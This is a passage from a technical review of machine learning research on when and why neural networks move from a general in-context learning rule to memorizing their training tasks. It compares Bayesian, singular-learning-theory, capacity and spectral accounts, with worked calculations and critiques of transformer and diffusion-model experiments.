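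ΔC(K) = ln 2 · (b_M^β − b_G^β)

and the log odds after t steps are

η = γ t^(1−α) ΔL(K) − ΔC(K)

Setting η to zero gives the crossover time:

t_x = [ΔC / (γΔL)]^(1/(1−α))

The network's predicted output is a blend in which the memorizing predictor has the share 1/(1 + e^(−η)). The same parameters therefore determine both when the switch happens and how gradual it is, which is easier to see after rewriting the log odds as

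η = ΔC [(t/t_x)^(1−α) − 1]

With 100 urns, the table occupies 25,600 bits. If the code for each predictor compresses to 4,000 bits and β = 1, ΔC is about 17,700. With α = 0.5, memorizing then goes from a 10% share to a 90% share over an interval of 0.05% of t_x. If β = 0.3, ΔC is only 6.9, and the same change lasts from 0.46 t_x to 1.74 t_x. Real switches are gradual, so the fit needs a β well below 1. Wurgaft and colleagues confirmed this by removing β from the model, which made the complexity penalty far too severe. Removing α made memorization come much too quickly.

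### How well the formula fits

Wurgaft and colleagues trained small transformers on the urn task, linear regression and a noisy version of item-label classification. For each set-up, they used 11 values of K, from 4 to 4,096, and followed each run for 100,000 steps to map how behaviour varied with K and training time. They made 72 such maps with different context lengths, task dimensions and network widths.

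For each map, they fitted α, β and γ to the transformer's predictions at 80% of the combinations of K and t, and held out the rest for checking. Park and colleagues instead chose separate blending weights for every combination, which would take more than 900 numbers for many of these maps. The three fitted parameters did nearly as well. The formula's predictions explained 97% of the variance in the transformers' outputs in regression, agreed with them at a rate of 0.92 in classification, and had a rank correlation of 0.97 with them in the urn task. In all three tasks, the predicted share of the memorizing predictor correlated with the measured relative distance at 0.98 or 0.99.

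These figures are less informative about t_x than they look. Over much of a map the network is close to one predictor or the other, so a formula that gets those regions right will have a high correlation even if it puts the boundary between them somewhat too early or too late. The formula also does not cover the earliest part of training. Wurgaft and colleagues apply it only after a blend of the two predictors describes the network nearly as well as it ever will, which they determine using a hand-chosen threshold.

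They tested the crossover time more directly in the urn task, with eight types of ball and 128 draws per sequence. Runs with up to 128 urns lasted 100,000 steps. To see the switch at higher K, they trained for two million steps with 256 urns and ten million with 512. The crossover time grew faster than linearly with K and stayed close to the predicted curve, except in the two longer runs, where the network moved towards memorizing more slowly than the formula predicts.

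Wurgaft and colleagues link the discrepancy to a problem they had already seen in shorter runs. According to the formula, the memorizing share must eventually reach 1, because the evidence for the better-fitting predictor keeps growing. But with a constant learning rate (the size of each training step), the relative distance often levelled off well below 1. They loosely compare this to random samplers, which are more likely to settle in the best state if their temperature falls slowly. Gradually lowering the learning rate brought the runs closer to the formula, so they did this throughout the experiment on crossover times. They think the benefit wears off in very long runs, which would explain the last two points.

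This explanation is plausible, but it isn't part of the model, which has no term for the learning rate. The benefit was also fragile. In regression, it appeared when the learning rate rose to its maximum over the first 500 training steps, and mostly disappeared when the rise took 5,000 steps. The two points that miss the curve also required runs 20 and 100 times longer than the rest, so they are the best available test of whether the formula works beyond the range where it fits well.

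### From the formula to a scaling exponent

Once K is large, the table of tasks takes up most of the memorizing predictor's file, so b_M grows in proportion to K and ΔC grows roughly as K^β. If the loss gap falls as K^(−δ), the crossover time follows

t_x ∝ K^((β+δ)/(1−α))

Unlike α and β, the exponent δ does not need fitting, because the loss gap can be calculated from the two predictors. In the urn example, the gap is about 9 − ln K nats per sequence as long as K is well below e⁹, or about 8,000. The gap is 6.9 nats at K = 8, 4.8 at K = 64 and about 3 at K = 512, and the local value of δ rises from 0.14 to about a third over that range. With far more than 8,000 urns, the training set closely approximates the whole distribution and the gap falls as 1/K, so δ approaches 1.

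The formula therefore predicts a curve that steepens on a log-log plot. At very large K, the exponent is (β + 1)/(1 − α), which is above 1 for any positive α and β. At moderate K, the exponent is above 1 only if α + β + δ is also above 1. For example, t_x grows as K^0.5 in this range if all three parameters equal 0.2. The faster-than-linear growth in the urn experiment thus depends on the fitted parameters, and slower growth over the same range would not have contradicted the general form of the model.

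Different parameters can also produce the same exponent. With δ = 0.5, the pairs (α = 0.35, β = 0.8) and (α = 0.6, β = 0.3) both give t_x ∝ K². A measured exponent of 2 therefore could not distinguish a network that learns efficiently and has a strong bias against complexity from one that learns inefficiently and has a weak bias, but the course of a single switch could. In the example with 100 urns, the change from a 10% to a 90% memorizing share would take less than 1% of t_x with the first pair, but would last from 0.38 t_x to 2.0 t_x with the second.

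### Could the fit have failed?

The model uses only three parameters to fit the hundreds of conditions in each map, and the versions with fewer parameters failed, so it could in principle be refuted. But Wurgaft and colleagues compared it only with reduced versions of itself, not with a different three-parameter formula. The held-out conditions come from the same grid of K and training time as the fitted ones, so they mostly test interpolation.

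The original Bayesian model failed in three classification maps, which used items with 16 dimensions instead of eight. When K was small, the transformers quickly memorized the items, although copying from the input worked almost as well. The compressed files for the two predictors were about the same size, so the difference in complexity did not favour memorizing. Wurgaft and colleagues multiplied the size of the generalizing predictor's code by five for these maps. The model then fitted well, though it still gave memorizing too little weight at some low values of K. The correction makes sense, since storing a few items may be easier for a transformer than building a copying circuit. But it shows that file size is an unreliable guide to what is complex for a transformer, and allowing such corrections makes the model harder to refute.

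A stricter test would measure the parameters separately. The derivation identifies α with the exponent of the training loss curve, so one could measure that exponent from the curve and compare it with the fitted α. One could also estimate ΔC from how gradual the switch is at one value of K, then use it to predict t_x at other values.

Turnbull and Simon (2026), in *You Don't Need Feature Learning to Do In-Context Learning*, make a related complaint. They derive the rise and fall of the general rule in regression using kernel machines, which combine a fixed set of features and never learn new ones, and they fit no curves to training runs. They also greatly delayed memorization in transformers, without changing the number of tasks, by removing some of the statistical differences between the training tasks and a bell curve. They argue that the number of tasks matters only through its effect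 on how close the tasks are to a bell curve. The table of tasks stays about the same size, so the Bayesian formula could accommodate this result if the change to the tasks shrinks ΔL. Computing ΔL for the altered tasks would show whether it shrinks enough to explain the delay.

Wurgaft and colleagues defend the model's abstraction by pointing to its predictive success. They borrow rational analysis from cognitive science, which explains behaviour as the best response to a problem under given constraints, without describing the mechanism. On this view, circuits that compete at different speeds could be how a network trades off fit against complexity. They also note that the switch occurs in the urn task, where a one-layer transformer never develops an induction head, so an explanation based on that circuit cannot cover every case. They call the link between file size and how complex a solution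 is for a transformer a crucial limitation, and suggest measuring instead how many effective parameters a network uses to implement the solution.

### A version based on the network's weights

Carroll and colleagues use such a measure, drawing on singular learning theory, a branch of statistics that Sumio Watanabe developed for models in which many parameter settings give the same predictions. The theory applies Bayes' rule to the weights. After n samples, a setting of the weights with average loss L has a probability proportional to its prior probability times e^(−nL). The probability of a solution is the total over all nearby settings, so it depends on both the lowest loss and how many settings have a loss close to it.

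Let V(ε) be the volume of nearby settings whose loss is within ε of the minimum. For small ε, this volume shrinks roughly as ε^λ. The exponent λ is the local learning coefficient. A solution with a small λ is simple in the sense that the weights can vary in many ways without much harm. Since n samples cannot reliably detect differences in loss much smaller than 1/n, the total probability of the solution is roughly e^(−nL) n^(−λ). Its negative logarithm is the free energy:

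F = nL + λ log n

Lower free energy means higher probability. In a regular statistical model with d parameters, λ equals d/2, as *Compressibility Measures Complexity* (2025) explains. The penalty is then ½ log n per parameter, which is about the length of code needed to record each parameter as precisely as n samples justify. In a neural network, λ can be much smaller than d/2. Like the size of a compressed file, λ measures complexity, but it does so for a particular network. The penalty grows only as log n.

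Two solutions have equal free energy when n/log n = Δλ/ΔL, where Δλ is how much larger the memorizing solution's coefficient is. If training steps take the place of samples, the switch comes at

t_x / log t_x = Δλ / ΔL

When Δλ/ΔL doubles from 1,000 to 2,000, t_x slightly more than doubles, from about 9,100 to 19,800. If Δλ/ΔL follows a power law in K, t_x follows nearly the same power law. The theory has no counterpart to α because it assumes that a learner makes full use of every sample.

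This gives three cases. With very few tasks, the memorizing solution has both a lower loss and a smaller λ, so the network should go straight to it. (The general solution need not be the simpler one. *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (2026) similarly finds that memorization is rational when there are too few data to justify the description length of a structured rule.) With an intermediate number of tasks, memorizing has the lower loss but the larger λ, so ridge regression should come first and memorizing later. With many tasks, memorizing lowers the loss so little and raises λ so much that the switch should come only after a very long time.

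To check this, Carroll and colleagues computed the losses of the two ideal predictors and estimated λ for each trained network. They let the weights wander randomly around their final values and recorded how much the loss rose on average. A small rise means that many nearby settings are almost as good, so λ is small. The gap between the two predictors' losses shrank as K grew, as expected. For networks that ended near the memorizing predictor, λ rose with K, and it exceeded the value for ridge regression at about the number of tasks where the temporary ridge phase first appeared. This agreement is the best evidence for their version, because they estimated λ without using the course of training.

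Above 32 tasks, however, the estimated λ stopped rising. Carroll and colleagues suggest that these networks may have learned the memorizing predictor incompletely. The loss on new tasks reached its minimum, which marks the start of the switch, at step 3,180 with 32 tasks and at step 14,700 with 128. If λ was the same in both cases, ΔL would have to fall about fourfold to explain the difference. A rough calculation suggests that it fell much less. Quadrupling the number of tasks adds ln 4, or 1.4 nats, to what the memorizing predictor has to learn from the input, and an early example in this set-up supplies about 2 nats. Less than one extra example out of 16 would therefore be enough, whereas ridge regression needs about eight examples to pin down a task. Either λ kept growing undetected, or something other than λ and ΔL delayed the switch.

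Carroll and colleagues did not try to predict t_x. They could not measure λ for the ideal predictors, because λ depends on the network, or for memorizing solutions at high K, because no network reached one. They also left out the smaller terms in the free energy, which could matter early in training. Their estimates of λ during training only partly support the account. At some of the lower intermediate values of K, λ rose sharply around when the loss on new tasks was lowest, as it should if a complex solution is replacing a simple one. At higher intermediate values, this rise was faint or absent, possibly because a general decline in λ hid it.

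### Can training steps stand in for data?

Both versions treat a longer training run as a larger dataset. In Bayesian inference, each sample permanently adds to the evidence. But stochastic gradient descent (SGD), the standard training method, uses each small batch once to adjust the network's weights, and the batch then influences later training only through those weights.

*A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory* (2026) lists conditions under which SGD approximates Bayesian inference: small steps, batches much smaller than the dataset, and gradient noise that varies slowly as the weights change. The weights then eventually follow a tempered posterior, a Bayesian posterior in which a temperature sets how strongly the loss counts. The temperature rises with the learning rate and falls with the batch size.

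But this temperature does not depend on the number of training steps. With a constant learning rate, further training brings the weights closer to one fixed distribution, but does not shift the balance from simplicity towards fit as more data would. If the final distribution favours memorizing, t_x is the time the network takes to reach it, which the kinetic account tries to explain.

Lowering the learning rate shifts the balance, because a lower temperature makes the loss count for more. In their long urn runs, Wurgaft and colleagues lowered the learning rate in proportion to t^(−1/2). If the network's weights stayed in equilibrium as the temperature fell, the factor multiplying the loss would have grown as t^(1/2), which has the same form as their γt^(1−α) with α = 0.5. This could be why a falling learning rate brought the networks closer to the formula.

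The runs of Carroll and colleagues are harder to explain this way. Their learning rate rose steadily for the first 50,000 steps, and for every K from 16 to 128 the switch began before step 15,000. The temperature was therefore rising as the networks began to move away from the simpler solution, even though a rising temperature should have favoured that solution. These networks used Adam, the optimizer on which AdamW is based, so the result for SGD may not carry over exactly. Still, the switch does not look like a system in equilibrium responding to growing evidence.

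The rising learning rate also affects the scaling exponent. Between 16 and 128 tasks, the step at which the loss on new tasks was lowest rose from 2,570 to 14,700. This is an average exponent of 0.84, so the start of the switch was delayed less than in proportion to the number of tasks, K. But later steps were larger, so time can instead be measured by how far the weights could have moved, using the sum of the learning rates so far. This sum grows as the square of the number of steps, which doubles the exponent to about 1.7, and the delay is then more than proportional to K. Neither exponent is precise, because there was only one run for each K and the times rise unevenly, from 3,300 steps with 46 tasks to 9,200 with 64.

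Other work on SGD gives the Bayesian account some support, but mainly for where training ends up. Hennick and De Baerdemacker (2025), in *Almost Bayesian*, model late training as diffusion through a porous material, in which dead ends and narrow passages slow the movement of the weights. They show that, within a region where λ is roughly constant, the weights settle into a tempered version of the Bayesian posterior that favours weight settings that SGD can easily reach. Their result leaves out the fast early phase of training, which they say affects how long the weights take to settle. The slowing they measure is compatible with the assumption that later steps contribute less evidence than earlier ones.

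*Langevin dynamics along the zero set of real-analytic potentials* (2026) notes that SGD searches for low loss on a fixed sample without any Bayesian updating, but that evidence is growing that it still tends to find the simpler solutions the theory favours. *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* (2026) describes the theory as verified for Bayesian learning in small models but only "conjecturally related" to the stages seen in SGD training. Carroll and colleagues think that loss and λ guide the development of neural networks by some principle that resembles Bayesian inference, but they leave its exact form open.

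### Networks that never switch

Memorizing lowers the training loss at every finite number of tasks K, so both versions of the account predict a finite crossover time, though it can be far too long to observe. Wurgaft and colleagues point out that t_x approaches infinity as ΔL approaches zero, so a model trained on enough tasks could keep using the general rule throughout any realistic training run.

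Carroll and colleagues consider four possible reasons why their networks with 362 or more tasks were still near ridge regression after 150,000 steps. One is that the networks may not have trained for long enough. But with 256 tasks, the loss on new tasks reached its minimum at step 29,700, which left networks with slightly more tasks plenty of time to begin switching. With 362 to 724 tasks, the minimum still came between steps 28,000 and 40,000, so some of these networks may have begun to move away from ridge regression too slowly for the change to show in the overall results.

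Another possibility is that the networks lost their ability to change. In all the runs, the estimated λ fell at about the point when a network with many tasks would have been due to switch. In smaller networks, a similar fall had coincided with many weights collapsing towards zero, which could make it hard to build a new solution. A third possibility is that gradient descent departs from Bayesian inference at this point. Raventós and colleagues had described the failure to memorize as non-Bayesian in-context learning, since the network does not use the best predictor for its training tasks. Carroll and colleagues suggest that the training may be non-Bayesian instead.

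Finally, the network may be too small to implement the memorizing predictor accurately enough to beat ridge regression. In that case the relevant ΔL, between the solutions the network can reach, is zero or negative, and no amount of training would cause the switch. Carroll and colleagues could not rule this out even for their main network. When they repeated the experiment with three smaller networks, the threshold number of tasks was slightly lower.

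## The capacity account: a network can store only so many tasks

According to the capacity account, some networks never switch to memorizing because they cannot store enough information. A network has a fixed number of weights, each of which stores a limited amount of information, while the table of tasks behind the memorizing predictor grows in proportion to K. In the strongest form of this account, there is a finite number of tasks, K_max, above which every memorizing solution the network can implement has a higher training loss than the general rule. Further training then cannot cause the switch, so t_x is infinite. K_max should differ from one network to another because it depends on what each network can implement.

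A network that memorizes very slowly can look just like one that has reached its storage capacity. Nguyen and Reddy tell the two apart by testing whether their memorization integral stays finite. They found that capacity did not limit their network, but they do not rule out that it limits others.

### A limit near 7,000 chains

The main evidence for a finite K_max comes from Gibson and colleagues, who trained two-layer transformers on K Markov chains with ten symbols. Their standard network had a width of 64 and was trained on 128 strings of 256 symbols at each step. The main runs used between 8 and 1,024 chains and lasted a million steps.

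No run can show directly that a network will never switch. At high K the training loss was still falling slowly, and Gibson and colleagues accept that longer training might eventually produce the switch. They therefore looked at how the delay between the onset of the generalizing phase and their loss-based switch point changes as K approaches the suspected limit. They found that it grows as

delay ∝ (K_max − K)^(−p)

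with p about 2 and K_max about 7,000.

This curve has no fixed scaling exponent. Its slope on a log-log plot is pK/(K_max − K), which is 0.2 at 700 chains, 1 at 2,333, 2 at 3,500 and 18 at 6,300. By itself, the formula predicts a delay only about a third longer at 1,024 chains than at 128. Memorizing eight times as many chains probably increases the time by more than a third even when the network has plenty of room, so a fit needs another term for this ordinary growth. The estimates of p and K_max depend partly on the form of that term. The steep part of the curve, which distinguishes a divergence from ordinary growth, begins only at several thousand chains, where the switch also takes longest to appear.

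The exponent p = 2 is fitted, and Gibson and colleagues do not derive it from any model of the network. A different exponent can give the same slope at a given number of chains if the limit, K_max, changes too. At 3,500 chains, the slope is 2 if p = 2 and K_max = 7,000, but also if p = 1 and K_max = 5,250, or if p = 3 and K_max = 8,750.

A shrinking loss gap, which is central to the Bayesian account, can hardly explain the divergence. In a string of 256 symbols, each of the ten symbols occurs about 26 times. Estimating what follows a symbol from 26 examples adds about 5 nats to the loss, so the generalizing predictor loses about 50 nats per string compared with a predictor that knows the chain. The memorizing predictor only has to identify the chain, which adds at most ln K, or 4.2 nats for 64 chains and 8.9 for 7,000. By this rough calculation, the loss gap ΔL falls by only a tenth between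 64 and 7,000 chains. Gibson and colleagues computed the losses of the two ideal predictors and also found them fairly stable over a wide range of K. A network able to memorize 7,000 chains would therefore still have a much lower loss than one that generalized.

### How many chains the network memorizes

Gibson and colleagues made a second estimate by counting memorized chains. They counted a training chain as memorized if the network's loss on strings from that chain was at least 0.001 per symbol lower than the generalizing predictor's loss on the same strings. The margin allows for chance, because the difference varied by about that much from chain to chain in networks trained on an unlimited supply of chains, which could not have memorized any.

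In each of four seeds, the fraction of memorized chains rose along an S-shaped curve during training. Gibson and colleagues fitted a sigmoid to each curve to estimate its final level. With more than about 256 chains, this level was below 100%, so the network would only ever memorize some of them. The level fell as the number of chains grew, and extending this decline in a straight line suggests that with more than about 5,000 chains, the network would memorize none. Gibson and colleagues regard this as consistent with the 7,000 from the delays. The two figures are close given how far both extrapolate, but the 5,000 estimate depends on the margin, since removing it changes the slope of the decline.

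A simple shortage of storage also wouldn't produce a straight line down to zero. A memory with room for 256 chains would hold a quarter of 1,024 chains and 5% of 5,000, and the fraction would never reach zero. If the network really memorizes nothing when there are more than 5,000 chains, it must be leaving room unused.

The number of weights supports the same conclusion. Each chain has ten rows of nine free probabilities, so storing it exactly takes 90 numbers. The standard network has about 91,000 weights, some 33,000 of them in its second MLP. At one number per weight, the second MLP would hold about 360 chains and the whole network about 1,000. The figure for the second MLP is close to the 256 chains at which complete memorization ended. Seven thousand chains would take 630,000 numbers, about seven times the number of weights, though the network could store them less precisely. The network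 therefore runs out of room for all the chains well before K_max, but until K_max it can still lower its loss by memorizing part of them.

### Where the bottleneck is

To find out what sets the limit, Gibson and colleagues traced the circuit that memorizes. It works in three steps. The first attention layer looks up the previous symbol, and the first MLP turns each pair of neighbouring symbols into a vector. The second attention layer then averages these vectors over the string. Finally, the second MLP combines the average with the current symbol and produces the probabilities for the next one:

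v = average of encode(previous symbol, symbol) over the string so far

prediction = decode(current symbol, v)

The averaged vector v identifies the chain, and the decoder supplies that chain's probabilities. The encoding of each pair of symbols has to be nonlinear. If it only added a vector for the first symbol to a vector for the second, the strings ABABAB and AAABBB would have nearly the same average, because A and B are equally common in both, even though the transitions between symbols differ.

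Several experiments support this description. Gibson and colleagues took v from a string produced by one chain and inserted it while the network was reading a string from another. The network then predicted the next symbol using the first chain's probabilities. The information in v about the chain's identity grew during training towards its maximum of log₂ K bits. Gibson and colleagues also trained simple decoders to read either the chain's identity or the string's pair frequencies from v. The vectors contained more information about identity than vectors optimized for pair frequencies would, but only when K was small enough for the network's width.

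Gibson and colleagues then built a reduced model that contains only these three steps. It receives neighbouring pairs directly, takes a plain average, and passes the result to the decoder. An induction head cannot form in this model, so it has no separate general rule to use. Its K_max is the number of chains at which its training loss is no longer lower than the generalizing predictor's. They located this point by binary search, using runs of 400,000 steps.

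Making the encoder deeper barely changed K_max, but increasing the dimension of v raised it roughly exponentially, up to about 100 dimensions. Removing one of the decoder's two hidden layers lowered K_max about tenfold, from somewhere between 1,000 and 10,000 chains to around 100.

The exponential growth makes sense if the difficulty lies in telling chains apart. Different strings from the same chain give slightly different averages, so each chain occupies a small cloud of possible vectors. Each additional dimension multiplies the number of clouds that fit without overlapping. If so, longer strings should also raise the limit, because the size of each cloud shrinks as 1/√N, where N is the string length. But the exponential growth cannot continue for long in a decoder of fixed size, because the decoder has to store a set of probabilities for every chain, which takes space proportional to the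 number of chains, K.

Once v has 100 dimensions, it can hold the frequency of every pair of symbols in the string, since there are 100 possible pairs. The decoder can work out the general rule from these frequencies. When v was large enough, the reduced model's loss on both old and new chains came close to that of the generalizing predictor as K grew. Full transformers whose second attention layer could only average also began to generalize once their width exceeded 100. A wide network can therefore memorize and generalize with the same circuit, so a switch between the two would not require one circuit to replace another.

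The reduced model is more useful for identifying which parts matter than for predicting the limit itself. The full transformer's decoder has one hidden layer, and with one hidden layer the reduced model can memorize only about 100 chains, not 7,000. A likely reason is that the full transformer already has an induction head. It can push its training loss below the generalizing predictor's by memorizing a few hundred chains and using the general rule for the rest, while the reduced model must memorize every chain. If so, the full transformer's limit also depends on how well it can combine the two strategies, which the reduced model leaves out.

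### Models that cannot memorize at all

In some theories, limited expressivity sets the threshold by design. Lu, Letey and colleagues (2024), in *Asymptotic theory of in-context learning by linear attention*, solved such a model for linear regression. Linear attention leaves out the softmax, the step that lets ordinary attention concentrate on a few items, and the model has no MLP. Apart from a minor term, its prediction is

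ŷ = x · Γu, with u = (D/N) Σⱼ yⱼxⱼ

where u is a crude estimate of the task from the N pairs in the input, and Γ is a D × D matrix that the model learns. (The inputs have variance 1/D, which is why the factor D appears.)

Multiplying by a fixed matrix Γ cannot reproduce the memorizing predictor's exponential weighting of the K training tasks, but it can still use those tasks in a cruder way. When K is less than the dimension D, the training tasks span only K of the D possible directions, so Γ can remove the components of u in the other directions, which must be noise if the task is a training task. This lowers the error on training tasks and raises it on new ones, which do extend in those directions. Once K exceeds D, the training tasks span the whole space, leaving no directions to remove.

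Lu and colleagues derived the size of the effect for very large D. When the contexts are long and the n training sequences numerous, the error on new tasks exceeds the error on training tasks by

(1 − K/D) · (1 + cσ²/(1 + σ²)) for K < D, and by 0 for K > D

where c = n/(ND) stays fixed. The first factor is the share of directions that the training tasks leave out. With shorter contexts the change is smoother, and the difference falls as D/K at large K. For the ideal memorizing predictor, by contrast, the difference closes only when K is exponentially large in D. A threshold at K = D is thus a property of linear attention. In the eight-dimensional regression task of Raventós and colleagues, it would lie at about eight tasks, whereas their transformer's threshold was above 16,000.

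Lu and colleagues also trained ordinary transformers with softmax attention and MLPs, for D = 20, 40 and 80. The difference between new and training tasks again shrank towards zero at a fixed ratio K/D, this time somewhat below 1. They suggest that the more powerful architecture needs fewer tasks to generalize. But every hidden layer had D + 1 units, so the networks also grew with D. The experiment therefore does not show whether the threshold followed the dimension of the task or the size of the network.

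The theory and its threshold have no bearing on the crossover time. Lu and colleagues obtain Γ from a formula for the best fit to n training sequences, so the theory has no training steps in which a switch could occur. Even if the model were trained step by step, it could not reach the memorizing predictor at any K, so it would have no later strategy to switch to. For such a model, t_x is undefined rather than infinite. Testing the capacity account requires a network that switches at low K and stops switching as K grows.

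### One limit for speed and another for capacity

Gibson and colleagues use both accounts, speed for the lower threshold and capacity for the upper one. Below about 94 chains, memorizing is faster than building an induction head, so the network never learns the general rule. Between 94 and 7,000, the general rule forms first, but memorizing later replaces it because it can reach a lower loss. Above 7,000, the network can no longer memorize well enough to achieve a lower loss than the general rule, so it keeps the rule permanently. They suggest that earlier studies disagreed about whether speed or capacity was responsible because they examined different thresholds. They also draw a parallel with diffusion models, which seem to stop memorizing beyond a certain dataset size.

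The division is attractive, and it allows the kinetic and Bayesian accounts to differ about the middle range. But the evidence is stronger for the lower threshold than for the upper one. Gibson and colleagues moved the lower threshold by changing the speed of a single circuit in the full transformer. For the upper one, they varied the dimension of v and the depth of the decoder only in the reduced model, and they call a limit on expressivity the "likely" cause. A comparable test of the upper threshold would be to enlarge the second MLP of the full transformer and see whether K_max rises while the delays at low K stay the same.

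### A real limit or a run that ends too soon

The apparent limit could still come from ending the runs too soon. Extending Song and Ye's formula for random labels to a network at full capacity gives about 800,000 passes over the data, compared with 3,600 at half capacity. Someone who always stopped after 3,600 passes would conclude that networks can store only half as much as they actually can. A network that already follows a general rule memorizes even more slowly.

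The objection also applies to the reduced model. Its limit is the point where memorizing no longer becomes the dominant strategy within 400,000 steps, and a deeper decoder may learn faster. The tenfold difference in this limit between one and two hidden layers could therefore partly reflect learning speed. The objection is weaker there than for the full transformer because the reduced model has no induction head to slow memorization.

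The partial memorization above 256 chains is the best evidence that the network isn't just short of training time. If it were, the fraction of memorized chains should keep rising, but the fitted curves level off. The network wasn't short of examples either, since with 1,024 chains, a million steps supply 125,000 strings from each. Still, the final levels come from the fitted sigmoids, and a curve that rises very slowly is hard to distinguish from one that has stopped. This evidence also bears more on whether the network can memorize every chain than on whether memorizing some of them stops being worthwhile at 7,000.

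Longer runs would help to distinguish a capacity limit from a power law. Suppose a network can switch with at most 5,000 chains in a given training time. If K_max is 7,000 and p is 2, training four times as long would halve the distance to the limit, raising the maximum to 6,000 chains. Under a power law with exponent 2, the maximum would rise to 10,000.

Even a permanent limit could come from weight decay rather than a lack of storage. Gibson and colleagues trained with weight decay strong enough to shrink any weight to about 37% of its size over a million steps unless the gradients maintain it. Each chain's share of the training data falls as 1/K, and so does the gradient that would maintain what the network has stored about that chain. At some K, the network may forget a chain as fast as it learns it, even with spare capacity. In item-label classification, weight decay helps cause the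 switch by weakening the copying circuit, but here it could prevent the switch. Repeating the high-K runs with weaker weight decay would show whether K_max changes.

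## The spectral account: memorization is the slow end of learning one solution

According to the spectral account, a network's behaviour can switch without any rival strategies. The network learns one solution, the one that best fits its training data, and it learns the broad features of that solution long before the fine detail. The broad features are almost the same for every training set from the same source, so a network that has learned only those also works on new examples. The fine detail is specific to the training set, and learning it makes the network worse on other data. The crossover time is the time it takes to learn the fine detail, so the account has to explain why this time grows with the size of the training set.

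### Why fine detail takes longer to learn

The mathematics comes from kernel machines, whose features never change during training. When training corrects the output for one input, the outputs for similar inputs shift too, and the kernel gives the size of this shift for each pair of inputs. If the output is too low for a range of similar inputs, correcting one also reduces the error on the others, so the error shrinks quickly. But if the output is too low for one input and too high for a similar one, the corrections largely cancel and the error shrinks slowly.

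An eigenfunction of the kernel is a pattern of errors that keeps its shape as it shrinks, and its eigenvalue, λ, is the rate at which it shrinks. (This λ has nothing to do with the local learning coefficient.) Any target is a sum of such patterns, or components, and the model learns each one independently. After training for time t, the fraction of a component that is still missing is

e^(−λt)

so the time to learn a component is about 1/λ.

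A target might have a broad component whose eigenvalue is 0.01 per step and a fine component whose eigenvalue is 0.00001, which gives learning times of 100 and 100,000 steps. After 500 steps, the model has learned 99% of the broad component and 0.5% of the fine one. After 5,000 steps, it has learned only 5% of the fine component. If the broad component holds for all examples and the fine one only for the training examples, the model follows a general rule from step 500 to step 5,000. It has learned half of the fine component after about 69,000 steps, which is the crossover time, and 90% after 230,000.

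The memorizing share in this example rises from 10% at 0.15 t_x to 90% at 3.3 t_x. Both times are fixed multiples of 1/λ, so an early marker of the switch and a late one would give the same scaling exponent. A real target has many fine components with different eigenvalues, which makes the switch more gradual and can give the two markers different exponents. The model keeps the broad component throughout the switch and only adds fine detail to it.

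### Copying in diffusion models

The best evidence for this picture comes from diffusion models. These models estimate how to change a noisy image to make it look more like a real one. The direction of this change, as a function of the noisy image, is the score. The score that exactly minimizes the training loss leads back to the training images, so a model that learned it perfectly could only make copies. The score for the whole distribution of images is much smoother. The two scores differ most when there is little noise, because the one that minimizes the training loss then points sharply inwards around each training image.

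Bonnaire and colleagues trained a four-million-weight U-Net, a convolutional network common in image generation, on faces. Copying began after about 300 steps per training image. With 1,024 faces, none of the generated images were copies after 190,000 steps, and 47% were after 1.62 million. When they divided the fraction of copies by its final level and plotted it against steps per training image, the curves for training sets of different sizes coincided. The point at which the training and test losses separate also scaled with the number of training images. Changing how close an image had to be to count as a copy did not change the scaling.

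With fewer than about 330 training images, the law predicts that copying starts before the 100,000 steps needed to generate good images, so there is no period of generalization. With 32,768 images, it predicts that copying starts at 9.8 million steps. The longest run lasted 11 million steps, and the two losses were still close together at the end.

Favero, Sclocchi and Wyart (2025), in *Bigger Isn't Always Memorizing*, independently found the same law in a wider range of models. They trained a U-Net with about 500 million weights on between 2,048 and 16,384 small colour photographs. After 262,144 steps, 1% of the images it generated were copies of training images when it was trained on the largest dataset, and 100% were copies when it was trained on the smaller ones. They took memorization to begin when the gap between the validation and training losses passed a fixed level. For several choices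 of level, the fitted exponent was close to 1. A fit to datasets of up to 2,048 images also predicted the onset for 16,384 images to within 12%, a stricter test than fitting a line through all the points.

The law also held for text. Favero and colleagues trained a transformer with 165 million weights to fill in missing characters, on 64 to 1,024 Wikipedia passages of 256 characters each. The onset again grew with an exponent close to 1. They also found linear growth when they continued training Stable Diffusion, a large text-to-image model, on up to 8,192 captioned images. *Understanding diffusion models requires rethinking (again) generalization* (2026) reports the same law and argues that it largely explains why large diffusion models rarely copy, since memorizing their datasets would take longer than any reasonable training run.

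Another experiment suggests that the early solution does not depend on the particular training set. Favero and colleagues trained two models on separate sets of 2,048 faces and had both generate images from the same random noise. The images were nearly identical until memorization began, and then each model's images grew more like its own training set. The spectral account predicts this, but two models with a separate circuit for the general rule would also generate similar images before they memorized.

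The general solution can itself contain fine detail. Favero and colleagues showed this with strings from artificial grammars whose rules have several levels. Learning all the rules of a three-level grammar took about 4,096 training strings. A model trained on 256 strings produced grammatical output only by copying, while one trained on 16,384 produced new grammatical strings well before it began to copy. In a five-level grammar with 1,024 strings, the model learned the lower levels first, but its errors on the deepest rules fell only when copying began. A network may therefore start to memorize before it has learned the whole general rule, so the two components need not be cleanly separated as they are in the example above.

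### Dilution, not repetition

The linear law still held when Bonnaire and colleagues used the whole dataset in every step, which rules out repetition of examples as its cause. For faces, this test covered only 128 to 512 images. They found the same law when they repeated the test for n up to 4,096, using a small network and eight-dimensional data from two overlapping bell curves. Switching from SGD to Adam shortened both the time to generalize and the time to memorize, but memorization time remained proportional to n.

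Favero and colleagues kept n at 128 and varied the batch size instead, from 8 to the full 128. The onset came after the same number of steps, although the network with the largest batch had by then been trained on each example 16 times as often as the one with the smallest. The number of presentations therefore cannot determine the onset.

This is probably because a larger dataset dilutes each example's influence. Each training step follows the average gradient of its batch. With n examples in the dataset and B in each batch, a given example appears in a fraction B/n of the steps and contributes 1/B of the average each time. Its average influence per step is therefore 1/n, whatever the batch size.

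In the simplest kinetic law, recall wins after a fixed number of sightings, so the crossover time is proportional to K/B. The crossover time here does not depend on B, which contradicts that law. A version that counts total influence instead of sightings would make the time proportional to K and independent of B. The linear law is therefore compatible with a race between two circuits, provided that the speed of memorization depends on each example's share of the gradient.

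### Solving the model with random features

Bonnaire and colleagues derived the linear law for a network simple enough to solve exactly. Its first layer has H units with fixed random weights, and training adjusts only the second layer. The n training examples are vectors of D numbers drawn from a normal distribution. Because the output is linear in the trained weights, the error in each component decays exponentially, as in the example above. The rates depend on the eigenvalues of an H × H matrix that measures how strongly each pair of hidden units responds together to noisy training examples. A component with eigenvalue λ takes time proportional to H/λ to learn.

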